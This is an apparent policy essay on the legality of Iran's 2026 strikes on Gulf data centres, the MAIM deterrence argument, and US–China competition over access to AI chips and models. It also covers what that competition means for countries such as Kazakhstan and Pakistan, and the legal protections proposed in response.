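Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis written that March, found no public evidence that any of the warring states used these sites. American rules normally require contractors to keep military data inside the United States or on Defense Department premises, so keeping it in an ordinary Gulf data centre would have needed special permission. Running AI there is somewhat more plausible than storing data, because nearby computers respond faster, which helps with urgent tasks. That is a reason to suspect military use, but a building does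 not become a lawful target on suspicion alone.

Some critics blame the United States for the danger. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that Washington made building these data centres a test of loyalty and then made them serve its military. The first claim is easier to support than the second, at least for the sites that Iran struck.

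### The two-part test for a military target

Under the law of armed conflict, every object is either a military objective, which an enemy may attack, or a civilian object, which it may not. The definition of a military objective comes from a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Iran, Israel and the United States never joined the treaty, but states accept the definition as customary law that binds everyone.

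An object has to pass both parts of the test:

1. By its nature, location, purpose or use, it makes an effective contribution to military action.
2. Destroying, capturing or disabling it, wholly or partly, offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

A data centre is not military by nature, so the first part of the test usually depends on its current use or on reliable evidence of how the enemy intends to use it. The particular building has to serve the armed forces, so Amazon's contract with the Pentagon is not enough. Storing battlefield intelligence or running military AI would count, but storing personnel files for park rangers employed by the US Army Corps of Engineers would not.

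In the second part, the advantage has to be *military*. Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, from July 2026, explains that political, economic or psychological gains do not count, nor does general pressure on an enemy to give up. A state that strikes a data centre to make its owners or host plead with Washington therefore gains nothing that would make the strike lawful. A tribunal that heard claims from the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia took the opposite view, writing that effective pressure to end a war was an obvious military advantage, but the July article treats this as a mistake.

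The United States interprets the first part more broadly than most countries, to include objects that *sustain* an enemy's war effort, such as oil exports that pay for weapons. Most states and scholars reject this because almost any profitable business could qualify. The majority view is safer for host countries, since a big data centre earns a great deal of money and could be a target under the US view.

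### When the attacker is unsure

On the prevailing view, an attacker who doubts whether an object is military must treat it as civilian. Under the Pentagon's manual, commanders are to do so unless their information indicates otherwise. Attackers do not need complete certainty, and how much doubt they may accept depends partly on how much is at stake and how much harm a mistake would cause.

Iran's explanation for the March attack appears to conflict with the rule that an attacker must first find out what a site is for. If Iran struck the Bahrain site to identify its purpose, it did not know that purpose beforehand. According to Just Security, Iran more likely attacked because American forces might have been using the buildings. The legal question would then be how strong Iran's evidence was, and Iran has published none. If the sites were not being used for military work and were not about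 to be, the strikes were unlawful.

Retaliation would not legally justify the later attacks. A *reprisal* is an otherwise unlawful act meant to make an enemy stop breaking the law. Where the law allows one, the victim state must first demand that the violations stop, try other means and give a warning, and it may act only against the state responsible. According to the July article, Iran could not answer American violations by hitting a desalination plant in Kuwait. The same reasoning probably protects a data centre in Bahrain, although Iran could reply that an American company owned it.

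### Counting the harm at a dual-use site

A *dual-use object* serves both civilians and armed forces. Once it passes the two-part test, it is a military objective, however many civilians use it. The attacker must still take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm and consider whether the expected harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, though lawyers disagree about what to count in that comparison.

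The United States and Israel hold that if a building cannot be divided, all of it is military, so damage to its civilian parts does not count. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that an attacker must count harm to parts it can identify as purely civilian. Suppose a data centre has ten identical halls, one of them military. An attacker could disregard the other nine under the first view, but under the ICRC's it would have to count harm to all nine and consider whether a cyberattack or a more precise weapon could disable the military hall alone.

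Both views count people inside and around the building, as well as indirect physical harm that the attacker could foresee, such as the death of a patient whose hospital lost its records. Neither counts inconvenience, and lawyers have not settled whether the loss of a working service can count when nobody gets hurt. They also dispute whether data is an "object" at all. An attacker might therefore not have to count the destruction of a company's only copy of its accounts. A labourer's inability to send money home for a week might not count either, unless his family went hungry as a result.

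If military data is also stored on another continent, destroying one copy brings little advantage, which makes it harder to justify much civilian harm.

### If one server hall runs military AI

Changing a single fact about a building can change the answer. The cases below apply the rules in the two Just Security articles.

| What the building does | May an enemy attack it? | Does damage to civilian servers count? |
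|---|---|---|
| No military work | No | Any such damage is unlawful |
| One hall of a single building runs military AI | Yes. Most lawyers treat the whole building as the target; a minority say only that hall, if the attacker can identify it and hit it alone | No on the American and Israeli view; yes on the ICRC's |
| Military AI runs in a separate building on the same campus | Only that building | Yes, in the other buildings |
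| A hall ran military AI last month but has stopped | No, unless there is good reason to expect it to resume | Any such damage is unlawful |
| A hall trained a model that an army now runs elsewhere | No, unless it is still updating the model or doing other military work | Any such damage is unlawful |

The second row is the worst case for civilians because one customer in one hall can remove the protection of everyone else in the building. The others may never learn that this customer exists.

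Computing work also moves more easily than tanks or fuel. About three hours after it first reported trouble in Bahrain, AWS announced that it had shifted traffic for most services out of the damaged zone. A military task could leave a building just as quickly, so an attacker's information might be out of date before its missile arrived. A careful commander would therefore attack less often, but others might decide that every building the company owns is a legitimate target. The law forbids this because each target needs its own assessment.

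### A deadlock built on the threat of sabotage

Iran attacked these data centres during a war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that the threat of such attacks could keep the peace between AI powers. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, no state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, because each knows its rivals would sabotage the project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already roughly in this position.

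The argument depends on four premises. The first is that states could not tolerate a rival having *superintelligence*, AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, because the rival might use it to dominate everyone, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. The second is that other states would notice a bid for it in time. The third is that they could stop it, because a large AI project has many weak points. They could begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks on power or cooling, and as a last resort bomb the data centres, though Hendrycks and his co-authors think that bombing would probably be unnecessary. The fourth is that each state would rather hold back than see its own project wrecked.

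The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of the research institute RAND questioned the comparison in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state practising MAIM would have to strike first, against a rival that had not attacked anyone. MAIM is also mainly a threat of denial rather than punishment, because it works by making the rival's project fail.

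A threat of sabotage that looks formidable can fail to deter if the rival's chance of either noticing a bid in time or stopping it falls by a moderate amount. As an invented example, suppose a successful bid is worth 100 units to the state that makes it, and a sabotaged one loses it 30. If the rival has a 90 percent chance of noticing in time and then a 90 percent chance of stopping the project, the bid fails 81 percent of the time. Its expected value is 0.19 × 100 − 0.81 × 30, or about −5, so the state holds back. If the state spreads its computers over more sites and cuts the rival's chance of stopping the project to 70 percent, the bid fails only 63 percent of the time. The expected value rises to 0.37 × 100 − 0.63 × 30, or about 18, and the bid is worth making.

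### Can rivals see a bid coming, and would they agree that it was one?

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold's main objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) is that rivals can count chips and power lines, but satellites may not detect a better algorithm. Rivals could therefore miss a real bid for superintelligence or sabotage a harmless project. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply to critics that deterrence does not require perfect information. Thousands of employees and enormous electricity bills are indeed hard to hide from a determined intelligence service.

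The Iran war supports a little of each side's case. Iran found a construction site whose location was not public, which suggests that big buildings are hard to conceal. Yet by its own account it did not know what Amazon's computers in Bahrain were doing. China's spies are no doubt better than Iran's, but MAIM depends on knowing what happens inside data centres, which is harder than finding them.

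Even with perfect information, rivals would need to agree on what counts as a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors point to *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly improve their successors. But AI is taking over research gradually, and nearly every step also has an ordinary commercial use. A government might not recognise the dangerous step until its rival had taken it.

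Vague red lines can make a cautious state stay well back, and defenders of MAIM can point out that nuclear red lines were never very precise either. Vagueness may restrain a state that is tempted to go too far, but it is less helpful to one that wants to comply because, as Schelling pointed out, a threat also has to tell its target how to avoid the harm. If any new data centre might provoke an attack, holding back does not make a state safer. Both sides would need a line they could describe and check, and the United States and China have not agreed on one.

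### Can sabotage stop a project without starting a war?

A state with many data centres can lose one and carry on. Most of Amazon's Gulf customers moved to other regions, and the UAE now plans to spread its campus across separate sites. This makes it harder to stop an AI project by destroying buildings. But training a leading model usually needs very large numbers of chips working closely together, and these are much harder to move than a bank's records. Saboteurs could also attack the power supply, the code or the staff.

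Sabotage may only cause a delay, but in a close race a long delay could decide who finishes first. The Bahrain region was still down more than six months after the first strikes. Sabotage could also persuade the victim to build its next data centre under a mountain. Each side would then have a reason to strike before the other's defences were ready, so the two would not settle into a stable deadlock.

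The most serious objection to MAIM is the risk of escalation, since a missile strike on a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would be an attack on a nuclear power's own soil. Proponents answer that covert sabotage and cyberattacks would come first, and that fear of war would restrain both sides. This may often be true, but the same fear would also weaken the threat. If a government is too afraid of war to bomb a data centre and its quieter methods fail, it must either give in or bomb the data centre anyway. A cyberattack on the power grid might also look like the start of a general attack.

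Iran's strikes in the Gulf are weak evidence of whether China would attack data centres in peacetime to stop a rival from building superintelligence. Iran was already at war with the United States, so it had less to fear from escalation than China would, and it had a different aim.

### What this implies for host countries

Nobody has yet carried out a MAIM strike, so its consequences for third countries can only be inferred. The stability–instability paradox suggests that if attacking a nuclear rival at home is too dangerous, the rival's data centres abroad become more attractive targets, because the rival may hesitate to risk nuclear war over a building in another country.

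The inference is weaker if states keep their most important AI projects at home, as Washington would have good reasons to do, including the fear of spies. Striking an American data centre in a third country would then do little to stop a bid for superintelligence, and would mainly serve to send a warning or hurt American companies. The host's people would suffer for the sake of deterrence, even though their data centre had almost nothing to do with that bid. Abu Dhabi's 5-gigawatt campus would be a middle case, because it is large enough to matter in an AI race whatever its owners intend to run there.

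Harm to these people is a side effect of MAIM, because the plan does not depend on it. A saboteur who wants to ruin a training run would do just as well if the building were empty and served no banks. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend putting data centres in remote places to limit this kind of harm. Distance would protect the neighbours from a blast, but it would not help people hundreds of miles away whose services ran on the same machines. If the attacker instead wants the host country to expel the data centre, the residents become leverage, and the attacker has a reason to hit the services they rely on most.

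The law would probably forbid most strikes on data centres in third countries. A commercial company training a powerful model is not necessarily contributing to military action. The test requires reliable evidence of intended military use, and a fear that a rival might one day become dominant falls well short of that. In peacetime, the UN Charter's ban on force would also protect the host country. But a government convinced that its survival was at stake might break either rule, and it could damage a data centre through a cyberattack without admitting responsibility.

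A host country may not know that one of its data centres could become a target. Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, reportedly used Microsoft computers in the Netherlands to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls and run an OpenAI model. Microsoft cut off the unit's access in 2025. The Netherlands was not a party to that war, but on a broad reading of the two-part test, a foreign customer's files could have made one of its data centres a military target. To avoid this, a government would need to know what its foreign-owned data centres were doing for other countries' armed forces, and cloud companies do not normally disclose what their customers run.

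## Access to chips and AI models as leverage over non-aligned countries

A supplier can cut off a country's access to foreign computers without anyone bombing them. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most capable AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, explains that the company switched both models off for everyone that night because sorting users by nationality was impractical on a shared cloud service.

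According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and objected that other companies' models could already do what the bypass allowed. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return the next day, nineteen days after the shutdown.

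By several accounts this was the first export control on particular AI models, as opposed to chips. It probably did little lasting damage, because Fable had been out for only three days and Anthropic's older models kept working. Washington did not ask any foreign government for anything in return, so this was not coercion, but it showed other governments how fast they could lose access. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo that draws on a workshop held five days later, reports that the main reaction abroad was concern about an American "kill switch" rather than about misuse of the models.

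### What a supplier can cut off, and how fast

The United States and China have 90 percent of the world's computing power and employ 70 percent of its top machine-learning researchers, according to figures quoted in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026). Even large countries depend on these two countries. Gupta reports that 90 percent of India's AI computing runs on American servers, and that all 38,000 processors in the Indian government's AI programme are foreign. South Korea has committed $75 billion to its own AI, but its national model project runs on Nvidia chips.

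A country would not lose everything at the same speed:

| What the supplier stops | When customers feel it | What keeps working |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of new chips | Over months or years | Chips already in the country |
| Cloud services | Within hours | Anything customers have copied elsewhere |
| A model that runs on the supplier's computers | Within hours | Other suppliers' models, and any the customer has downloaded |
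| New versions of a downloadable model | Slowly, as the old version falls behind | The version customers already have |

Refusing to sell chips therefore mostly limits what a country can build next, while ending a cloud service takes away something people already use. Gupta also describes a "soft kill switch", in which a supplier slows a service down, makes it less accurate or substitutes an older version. She gives no example of a supplier doing this, but a customer would have trouble proving that it had happened.

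She does document two refusals, both in wars. In 2022 Ukrainian sea drones heading for Russian warships in Crimea lost their connection because Elon Musk, whose company runs the Starlink satellite network, had decided not to activate it there. In 2026 the satellite company Planet Labs said it would withhold images of Iran and the surrounding war zone indefinitely, with case-by-case exceptions. Musk made his own decision, while Planet Labs acted at the request of the White House, so customers have to worry that either a company or its government could cut them off. No international rule requires a supplier to give notice before it cuts off a service or to treat both sides of a war alike.

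Neither supplier was trying to make a non-aligned government change its policy. Washington came closer in 2026, when it warned its partners against taking part in a rival Chinese initiative.

### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the minerals, chips, energy and computing that AI needs. Seven countries signed its declaration at the first summit, according to Asia Society (2026). Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* reports that by the second summit, in June 2026, it had 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, and notes that critics call it non-binding and unfocused. Italy joined in July.

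On 15 November ten members signed a further declaration in San Francisco: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. They proposed working groups on subjects such as supply chains and technology security. The State Department had announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of it Congress had approved or how much had been spent. It also could not confirm that a contractor had been found for a planned $50 million system for checking cargo in Panama.

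China's answer was the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 governments founded in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Two months earlier, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that Beijing had been winning support in developing countries since 2023 with a series of AI proposals, while Washington stayed wary of international forums. They acknowledged that China's engagement may have been more performance than substance, but thought it could still spread Chinese technical standards and help Chinese companies sell their models.

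| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Leading power | United States | China |
| Some members | Japan, India, the UAE, Chile | Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia |
| What it offers | Advanced chips, manufacturing jobs and a place in AI supply chains | A voice in setting AI standards, and finance for infrastructure |
| Stated attitude to joining the other | Hostile | Open to all |

Some of these entries, including Chile's and Indonesia's membership and the promise of infrastructure finance, come from Voronoi's *The AI Cold War* (2026), a short post on a data-graphics site. According to the post, Vietnam and Saudi Arabia had joined neither bloc by August. Cheap, open-source Chinese models are another attraction, though countries can download them without joining WAICO.

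Washington's main condition is loyalty. The State Department warned that countries "can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica" while substantively taking part in initiatives with a competing vision for AI, according to *Everyone is hedging* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune. The word "substantively" lets Washington decide what counts as disloyal, much as Moscow once claimed the right to judge what Austria's neutrality allowed. Beijing's public message is softer. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, told the Associated Press that this is largely because Beijing still has to build a coalition, while Washington already has strong allies.

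Access can also come with surveillance. In February the Emirati company G42 proposed a system that would continuously show where its American chips were and who was using them, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*. G42 meant to reassure Washington that the chips would not reach unauthorised users. But such a system might also make threats more tempting, because a supplier that knows who is using which chips could punish one country without losing its other customers. Anthropic had to switch its models off for everyone because it could not separate its users.

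### Kazakhstan joins both

In October, RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* counted Kazakhstan as the only member of both Pax Silica, the American initiative, and WAICO, the Chinese one. Kazakhstan has about 21 million people and borders both Russia and China. It gets about half of its export income from oil and has been trying to diversify for decades. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington in June and was in Shanghai three weeks later for the founding of WAICO. The next day, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev stood at Xi's right for the official photograph at an AI conference there and spoke second.

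Kazakhstan needs American technology most. Both of its national supercomputers use Nvidia chips, and the first opened late because the country had to wait for an American export licence. A much bigger project is under way in the coal-mining city of Ekibastuz, where Firebird, an American data-centre developer, is to install 100,000 processors as part of a planned $10 billion investment. The minister hopes to have 186 megawatts running in 2027. Google has agreed to run part of its cloud from the capital, Astana. Developers built the country's two main Kazakh-language models from models that Meta had published for anyone to download.

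If the US government turned against Kazakhstan tomorrow, the supercomputers and the language models would keep working, but Google's service could stop at once and the chips for Ekibastuz might never arrive. Kazakhstan would lose expected investment and jobs. Most of its people would notice little at first, because the data centre is still under construction and they do not yet depend on it. They would be more exposed if banks and ministries came to rely on it.

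Kazakhstan also has things to bargain with. It has minerals that AI hardware requires, and cheap electricity at a time when Americans are resisting new data centres at home. Punishing it would deprive Nvidia and Firebird of a large project. Kazakhstan can also get money from China, whose direct investment there reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025, according to local officials.

RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* reported that by mid-September Washington was signalling that a country might not be able to belong to both blocs. On 2 October two Kazakh telecoms companies and Firebird's local arm nevertheless signed an initial agreement to build a data centre, though an export licence for 100,000 chips is much harder to get than such an agreement. Kazakhstan did not sign the San Francisco declaration in November, but neither did most other members of Pax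 Silica, so we can infer little from its absence. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told the Associated Press that her country was benefiting from both sides but was in a "very precarious spot".

So far this looks more like leverage over Kazakhstan than leverage over China through Kazakhstan. If Washington forced the country out of WAICO, Beijing would lose one of 29 founding members and some prestige, which would hardly make it concede anything. It would become triangular coercion if Washington used the chips to get something from Kazakhstan that could really hurt China, such as an end to mineral sales there.

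### Pakistan, and countries with even less to offer

Pakistan is also a founding member of WAICO but does not belong to Pax Silica, which its rival India joined in February. It has less than Kazakhstan to trade for chips. Its power stations ran short of gas when the Strait of Hormuz closed, so it is badly placed to sell cheap electricity to data centres. Its strengths lie outside AI, in its large population, nuclear weapons and usefulness as a mediator between Washington and Tehran. It could ask for better access in return for diplomatic help, but that help is valuable mainly during a crisis, while Kazakhstan can sell minerals every year.

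Pakistan's choice of bloc may matter less to ordinary users than to its government. In Geo News' *Choosing sides in the AI race* (2026), Mustafa Bilal argues that AI models are hard to control across a whole national ecosystem. If he is right, Pakistani students and companies can use both American and Chinese models whatever agreements their government signs, at least until a supplier blocks them. Stanford FSI distinguishes between tasks that "good enough" AI can handle and tasks that need the most advanced models. A country with modest needs could do a great deal with a free Chinese model on its own computers, so it would be hard to threaten.

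The Philippines, which has no leading chip or AI industry, won a place in Pax Silica partly by setting aside a 4,000-acre industrial zone. But it is an American treaty ally in an important location, so its success is weak evidence of what a landlocked, non-aligned country could get by offering land.

The poorest countries may have nothing that either rival needs. In *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* (July 2025), Leicht expected low-income countries to have especially little leverage, partly because AI threatens the digital jobs many of their workers were moving into. Stanford FSI likewise finds it unclear what leverage such countries have. Threatening a country also puts little pressure on a rival that doesn't need it, so the poorest countries are more likely to be neglected than threatened. Neglect could still be a serious loss if AI greatly improves medicine or farming elsewhere.

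### Does the rivalry help the countries in between?

Some analysts think competition gives other countries bargaining power. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, calls South Korea, Singapore and India *technological swing states*, meaning middle powers with both technical ability and the freedom to work with either side. Tran describes three strategies they use. They can hedge by putting off a commitment to either side, align with one power on some matters but not others, or act as go-betweens in setting rules, a strategy Tran calls normative intermediation.

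The argument for this last strategy is that governments have to rely on certificates, audits and disclosure rules, because nobody can fully explain how a large AI model reaches its answers and companies have commercial reasons not to disclose much about their models. A country can design a good audit without building the best model, and one that gets on with both superpowers may be able to design an audit that both will accept.

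Smaller countries also control some steps in making chips. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) gives the example of the Dutch company ASML, whose machines are essential for making advanced chips. China produces more raw silicon than any other country, but Germany and South Korea purify about 69 percent of the silicon it uses. Liu thinks countries with different strengths could form coalitions and bargain together.

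Others believe the room to choose is shrinking. Leicht mainly argues that middle powers control neither the chips nor the leading models, so what they can get depends on policies made in Washington and Beijing. If both superpowers treat AI mainly as a weapon and restrict access to it, a middle power must choose a patron. If both treat it as something to sell, a country with money can buy from either. A middle power is in the hardest position if Washington restricts its best systems while Beijing spreads cheaper ones, because a country that chooses the cheaper systems may later find that it needed the restricted ones.

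As of late 2026, US policy is mixed. The June order and the warning to Pax Silica members fit a policy of restricting access, but the planned sale of 100,000 processors to a founding member of WAICO does not.

All three of Tran's swing states have now joined Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco declaration. Gupta sees India's membership as dependence on terms set in Washington. Tran could reply that joining a non-binding group is selective alignment, and that India may have got good terms for it, but if staying out and joining both show flexibility, membership can't count as evidence either way. Tran does not, however, assume that a useful position automatically gives a country leverage or that its government planned the results.

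Stanford FSI suggests that a country may be able to use its leverage only once before its customers look for other suppliers. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea, which responded by developing its own suppliers. The superpowers face the same problem. The June shutdown strengthened the case for "AI sovereignty" in other countries, though replacing the most advanced American chips will take them much longer than it took South Korea to replace some chemicals.

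A few developments would help to decide between these readings:

- **Chips for Ekibastuz.** If they arrive while Kazakhstan is still active in WAICO, the American warning was weaker than it sounded. If Washington holds them back and says why, the room to choose has narrowed.
- **A second country in both blocs.** Kazakhstan alone could be an exception that both sides tolerate. Several such countries would be a pattern.
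- **The terms of access.** How long similar countries wait for licences and what they give up in return would be better evidence than membership lists, since governments can sign a non-binding declaration for show.
- **The gap between the best models and the free ones.** Leicht put it at about half a year in mid-2025. A small gap means that a country shut out by Washington gets slightly older AI, while a large one could leave it unable to compete.
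- **Treatment of the poorest.** If no country without minerals, a large market or a useful location gets access on terms like Kazakhstan's, then competition helps only those that already had something to sell.

For now, Kazakhstan's experience supports the first reading, because it has kept both memberships with no public sign of punishment from either superpower. But it is only one of about fifty countries in the two blocs, and the most important chips have not yet arrived. The pessimists are probably right about the poorest countries, although their case rests more on what those countries lack than on any record of failed negotiations.

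### When a withheld benefit becomes a threat

Coercion depends on threatened harm, and a country that never gets the chips it hoped for is no worse off than before. Cutting off West Berlin's coal or threatening the Gulf's drinking water was different because people already depended on those supplies. Most of what Washington now offers Kazakhstan is a future benefit, so withholding it would be much milder pressure than a siege.

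The difference disappears once people depend on the service for something essential and cannot replace it before they come to harm. Suppose a country's hospitals use a foreign AI service to check prescriptions and schedule operations. Moving to another supplier would take 60 days, and the staff could manage on paper for 10 (these numbers are invented). With 60 days' notice, the country would have to pay for the move, but patients would be safe. With no notice, patients would face 50 days of disrupted care. Even a shutdown as short as the one in June would leave 9 days that the staff could not cover.

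Payments can reach this point sooner than hospitals, as happened in the Gulf when the strikes on Amazon's data centres took down residents' banking apps. A supplier that threatened to order such services shut off unless the government closed a port or left a bloc would be holding the people who rely on them hostage, just as if it had threatened to bomb the data centre.

An offer of technology can become a threat without any change in its wording. Suppose a superpower tells a country, "Stay out of the other bloc and you will have our technology." A new customer can refuse and carry on as before. Ten years later, when the country's clinics and tax offices run on that technology, the same sentence is a threat to cut them off if the government joins the other bloc. This can happen without either side planning it. But a superpower that wants leverage later has a reason to be generous now, and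 its customers may be unable to tell this from ordinary competition for their business.

A backup weakens the threat of a cutoff, as West Berlin's fuel reserves did after the blockade. A hospital can rent the best model available and keep a simpler, downloaded one ready in case the supplier cuts off access.

Withholding AI can also leave people who have never used it worse off. Wong and Fedasiuk note that Anthropic's Mythos model could exploit previously unknown software flaws on an unprecedented scale. Once criminals or hostile states have such a tool, a country that cannot get one to find and fix its own flaws is in more danger than before such tools existed. Refusing to supply it may still be justified, because a model that helps a hospital's security team can also help the hospital's attackers. The June order did not distinguish between defenders and attackers, so any foreign security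 team using Mythos 5 lost it along with everyone else.

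## Protections proposed for the AI era

If a superpower threatened to shut down a country's clinics unless the government changed sides, it would be holding the patients hostage in the ordinary sense but probably not in the legal one. The 1979 International Convention against the Taking of Hostages defines the crime as seizing or detaining people, and threatening to kill, injure or keep them, in order to make a third party, such as a state, do something. This describes one kind of triangular coercion almost exactly, but it applies only when the captor has seized or detained someone, as the Iranians did who held 52 Americans in Tehran for 444 days from 1979. Iran's 2026 threat to the drinking water of Gulf cities endangered far more people but did not involve detaining them.

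### What the laws of war already forbid

Other rules come closer to covering the Gulf. The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 bans hostage-taking in war. Additional Protocol I bans attacks on civilians, and also threats of violence whose main purpose is to terrorise them. It bans starvation as a method of war and the destruction of essentials such as drinking-water installations in order to deny them to civilians. Most lawyers think these core rules also bind states outside the Protocol, such as Iran.

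The ban on starving civilians in war is fairly recent. In 1948 American judges at Nuremberg tried Field Marshal Wilhelm von Leeb, whose forces had orders to use artillery against civilians trying to escape from besieged Leningrad. The judges wished the law were different but found nothing in it that made the order a crime. General Scott's similar order at Veracruz a century earlier would also have been lawful.

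All these rules apply only in armed conflict. If a supplier stops selling chips to a country in peacetime, that is a trade dispute, however much harm follows. In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared that no state may use economic measures to make another give up its sovereign rights. But in 1986 the International Court of Justice held that an American trade embargo on Nicaragua did not break the customary rule against intervention. The law therefore places the fewest limits on the United States and China in trade and technology, their main areas of competition.

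### How well states obey

The most discouraging evidence comes from *Covenants Without the Sword* (Valentino, Huth and Croco, 2006), which examined every interstate war from 1900 to 2003 and estimated how many civilians each side killed on purpose. It found no evidence that states that had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions killed fewer than states that had not, even among democracies or when both sides had ratified. Excluding the two world wars did not change the result.

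States killed significantly more civilians when they were fighting long wars, wars of attrition or guerrillas, or when they wanted to conquer a lot of territory. Valentino and colleagues argue that states attack enemy civilians when they expect to gain from it, either by forcing an early surrender or by damaging war production. Civilians caught in a stalemate are at greater risk, because a war that neither side can win tends to become a long war of attrition.

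The political scientist James Morrow was more hopeful in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007). He scored states' compliance on particular issues, such as the treatment of prisoners, and found that they enforced the rules mainly through reciprocity, with each side responding in kind to the other's conduct. Reciprocity was stronger when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty. Democracies that ratified were more likely to comply, but ratification made no difference to how non-democracies behaved.

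Morrow's later book, *Order within anarchy*, used a similar design. It covers wars from the Boxer Rebellion to the Gulf War of 1991 and breaks each into pairs of enemies, according to New Rambler Review's *Gaming the Laws of War*. In the Second World War, for example, the United States and Japan are one pair and the United States and Germany another. Morrow rated both members of each pair on nine issues. According to a summary of the book, he again found that joint ratification improved compliance, and also that violations tend to come early in a war. A protection that governments start to arrange once a war has begun may therefore come too late.

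The two bodies of work conflict less than they seem to. Morrow found that compliance was worst on issues where individual soldiers had the most opportunity to break the rules. He notes in *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009) that states have mostly kept their treaties on chemical weapons but mostly broken limits on targeting civilians. Valentino and colleagues studied the protection of civilians, which is the part of the law that works least well by either account.

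Reciprocity also protects bystanders poorly. An army that uses gas can expect gas in return, but a country on neither side usually cannot respond in kind, so it depends on one of the rivals to retaliate for harm to its people. Voters might supply some of the missing pressure. Chilton's survey experiment in *The Laws of War and Public Opinion* gave qualified support to the idea that democracies comply when they expect the other side to do the same, but a bystander would still need some way to reciprocate.

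### Four questions to ask of a new promise

Morrow argues that international law works only as far as the parties can enforce it on themselves. A new protection is therefore more likely to hold if rivals can see a breach and each would lose by committing one. Someone will probably cheat in a long rivalry, so it also matters whether the protection still helps after a breach and how much of it the protected country can maintain alone.

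A rival's incentive to keep a promise depends on both the chance of detection and the size of the loss if it is caught. Suppose, with invented numbers, that breaking a promise gains a rival 10 units and that the other side's response, if it notices, does 30 units of harm. The expected loss is 7.5 units with a 25 percent chance of detection, which is less than the gain, but rises to 15 with a 50 percent chance, which is enough to deter cheating. If the victims are foreigners, however, the other side may respond weakly. A response that does only 8 units of harm would not deter cheating even if every breach were detected.

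These are rough answers for six proposals:

| Proposal | Can others see a breach? | Does each rival lose by breaking it? | Does it hold if one side cheats? | Can the country keep it up alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty on autonomous weapons | Seldom | Not much, once its enemy has the weapons | Probably not | No |
| Separate military computing | The host can, with inspections | Somewhat, since it endangers its own companies | Yes, building by building | Largely |
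| Digital emblem | The damage, but often not the culprit | A little | Mostly | It can mark its systems, but not make attackers care |
| AI-weapon-free zone or assurance | Foreign bases, but not software | Only if it needs nothing there | Doubtful | It can refuse bases in peacetime |
| Guaranteed access to AI | A shutdown, but not a slowdown | Yes, if customers can go elsewhere | Yes, if the other supplier steps in | Only with its own copy |
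| Pooled computing and reserves | Yes, among the members | The rivals promise nothing | Yes, unless every member loses supply at once | No, but a group can |

### A treaty on autonomous weapons

The UN defines an autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. The 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed such weapons for more than ten years, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wanted treaty negotiations to start by the end of 2026. The members' review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November without an agreement to start negotiations. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), a group of experts will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument", and governments will then decide whether to make it legally binding.

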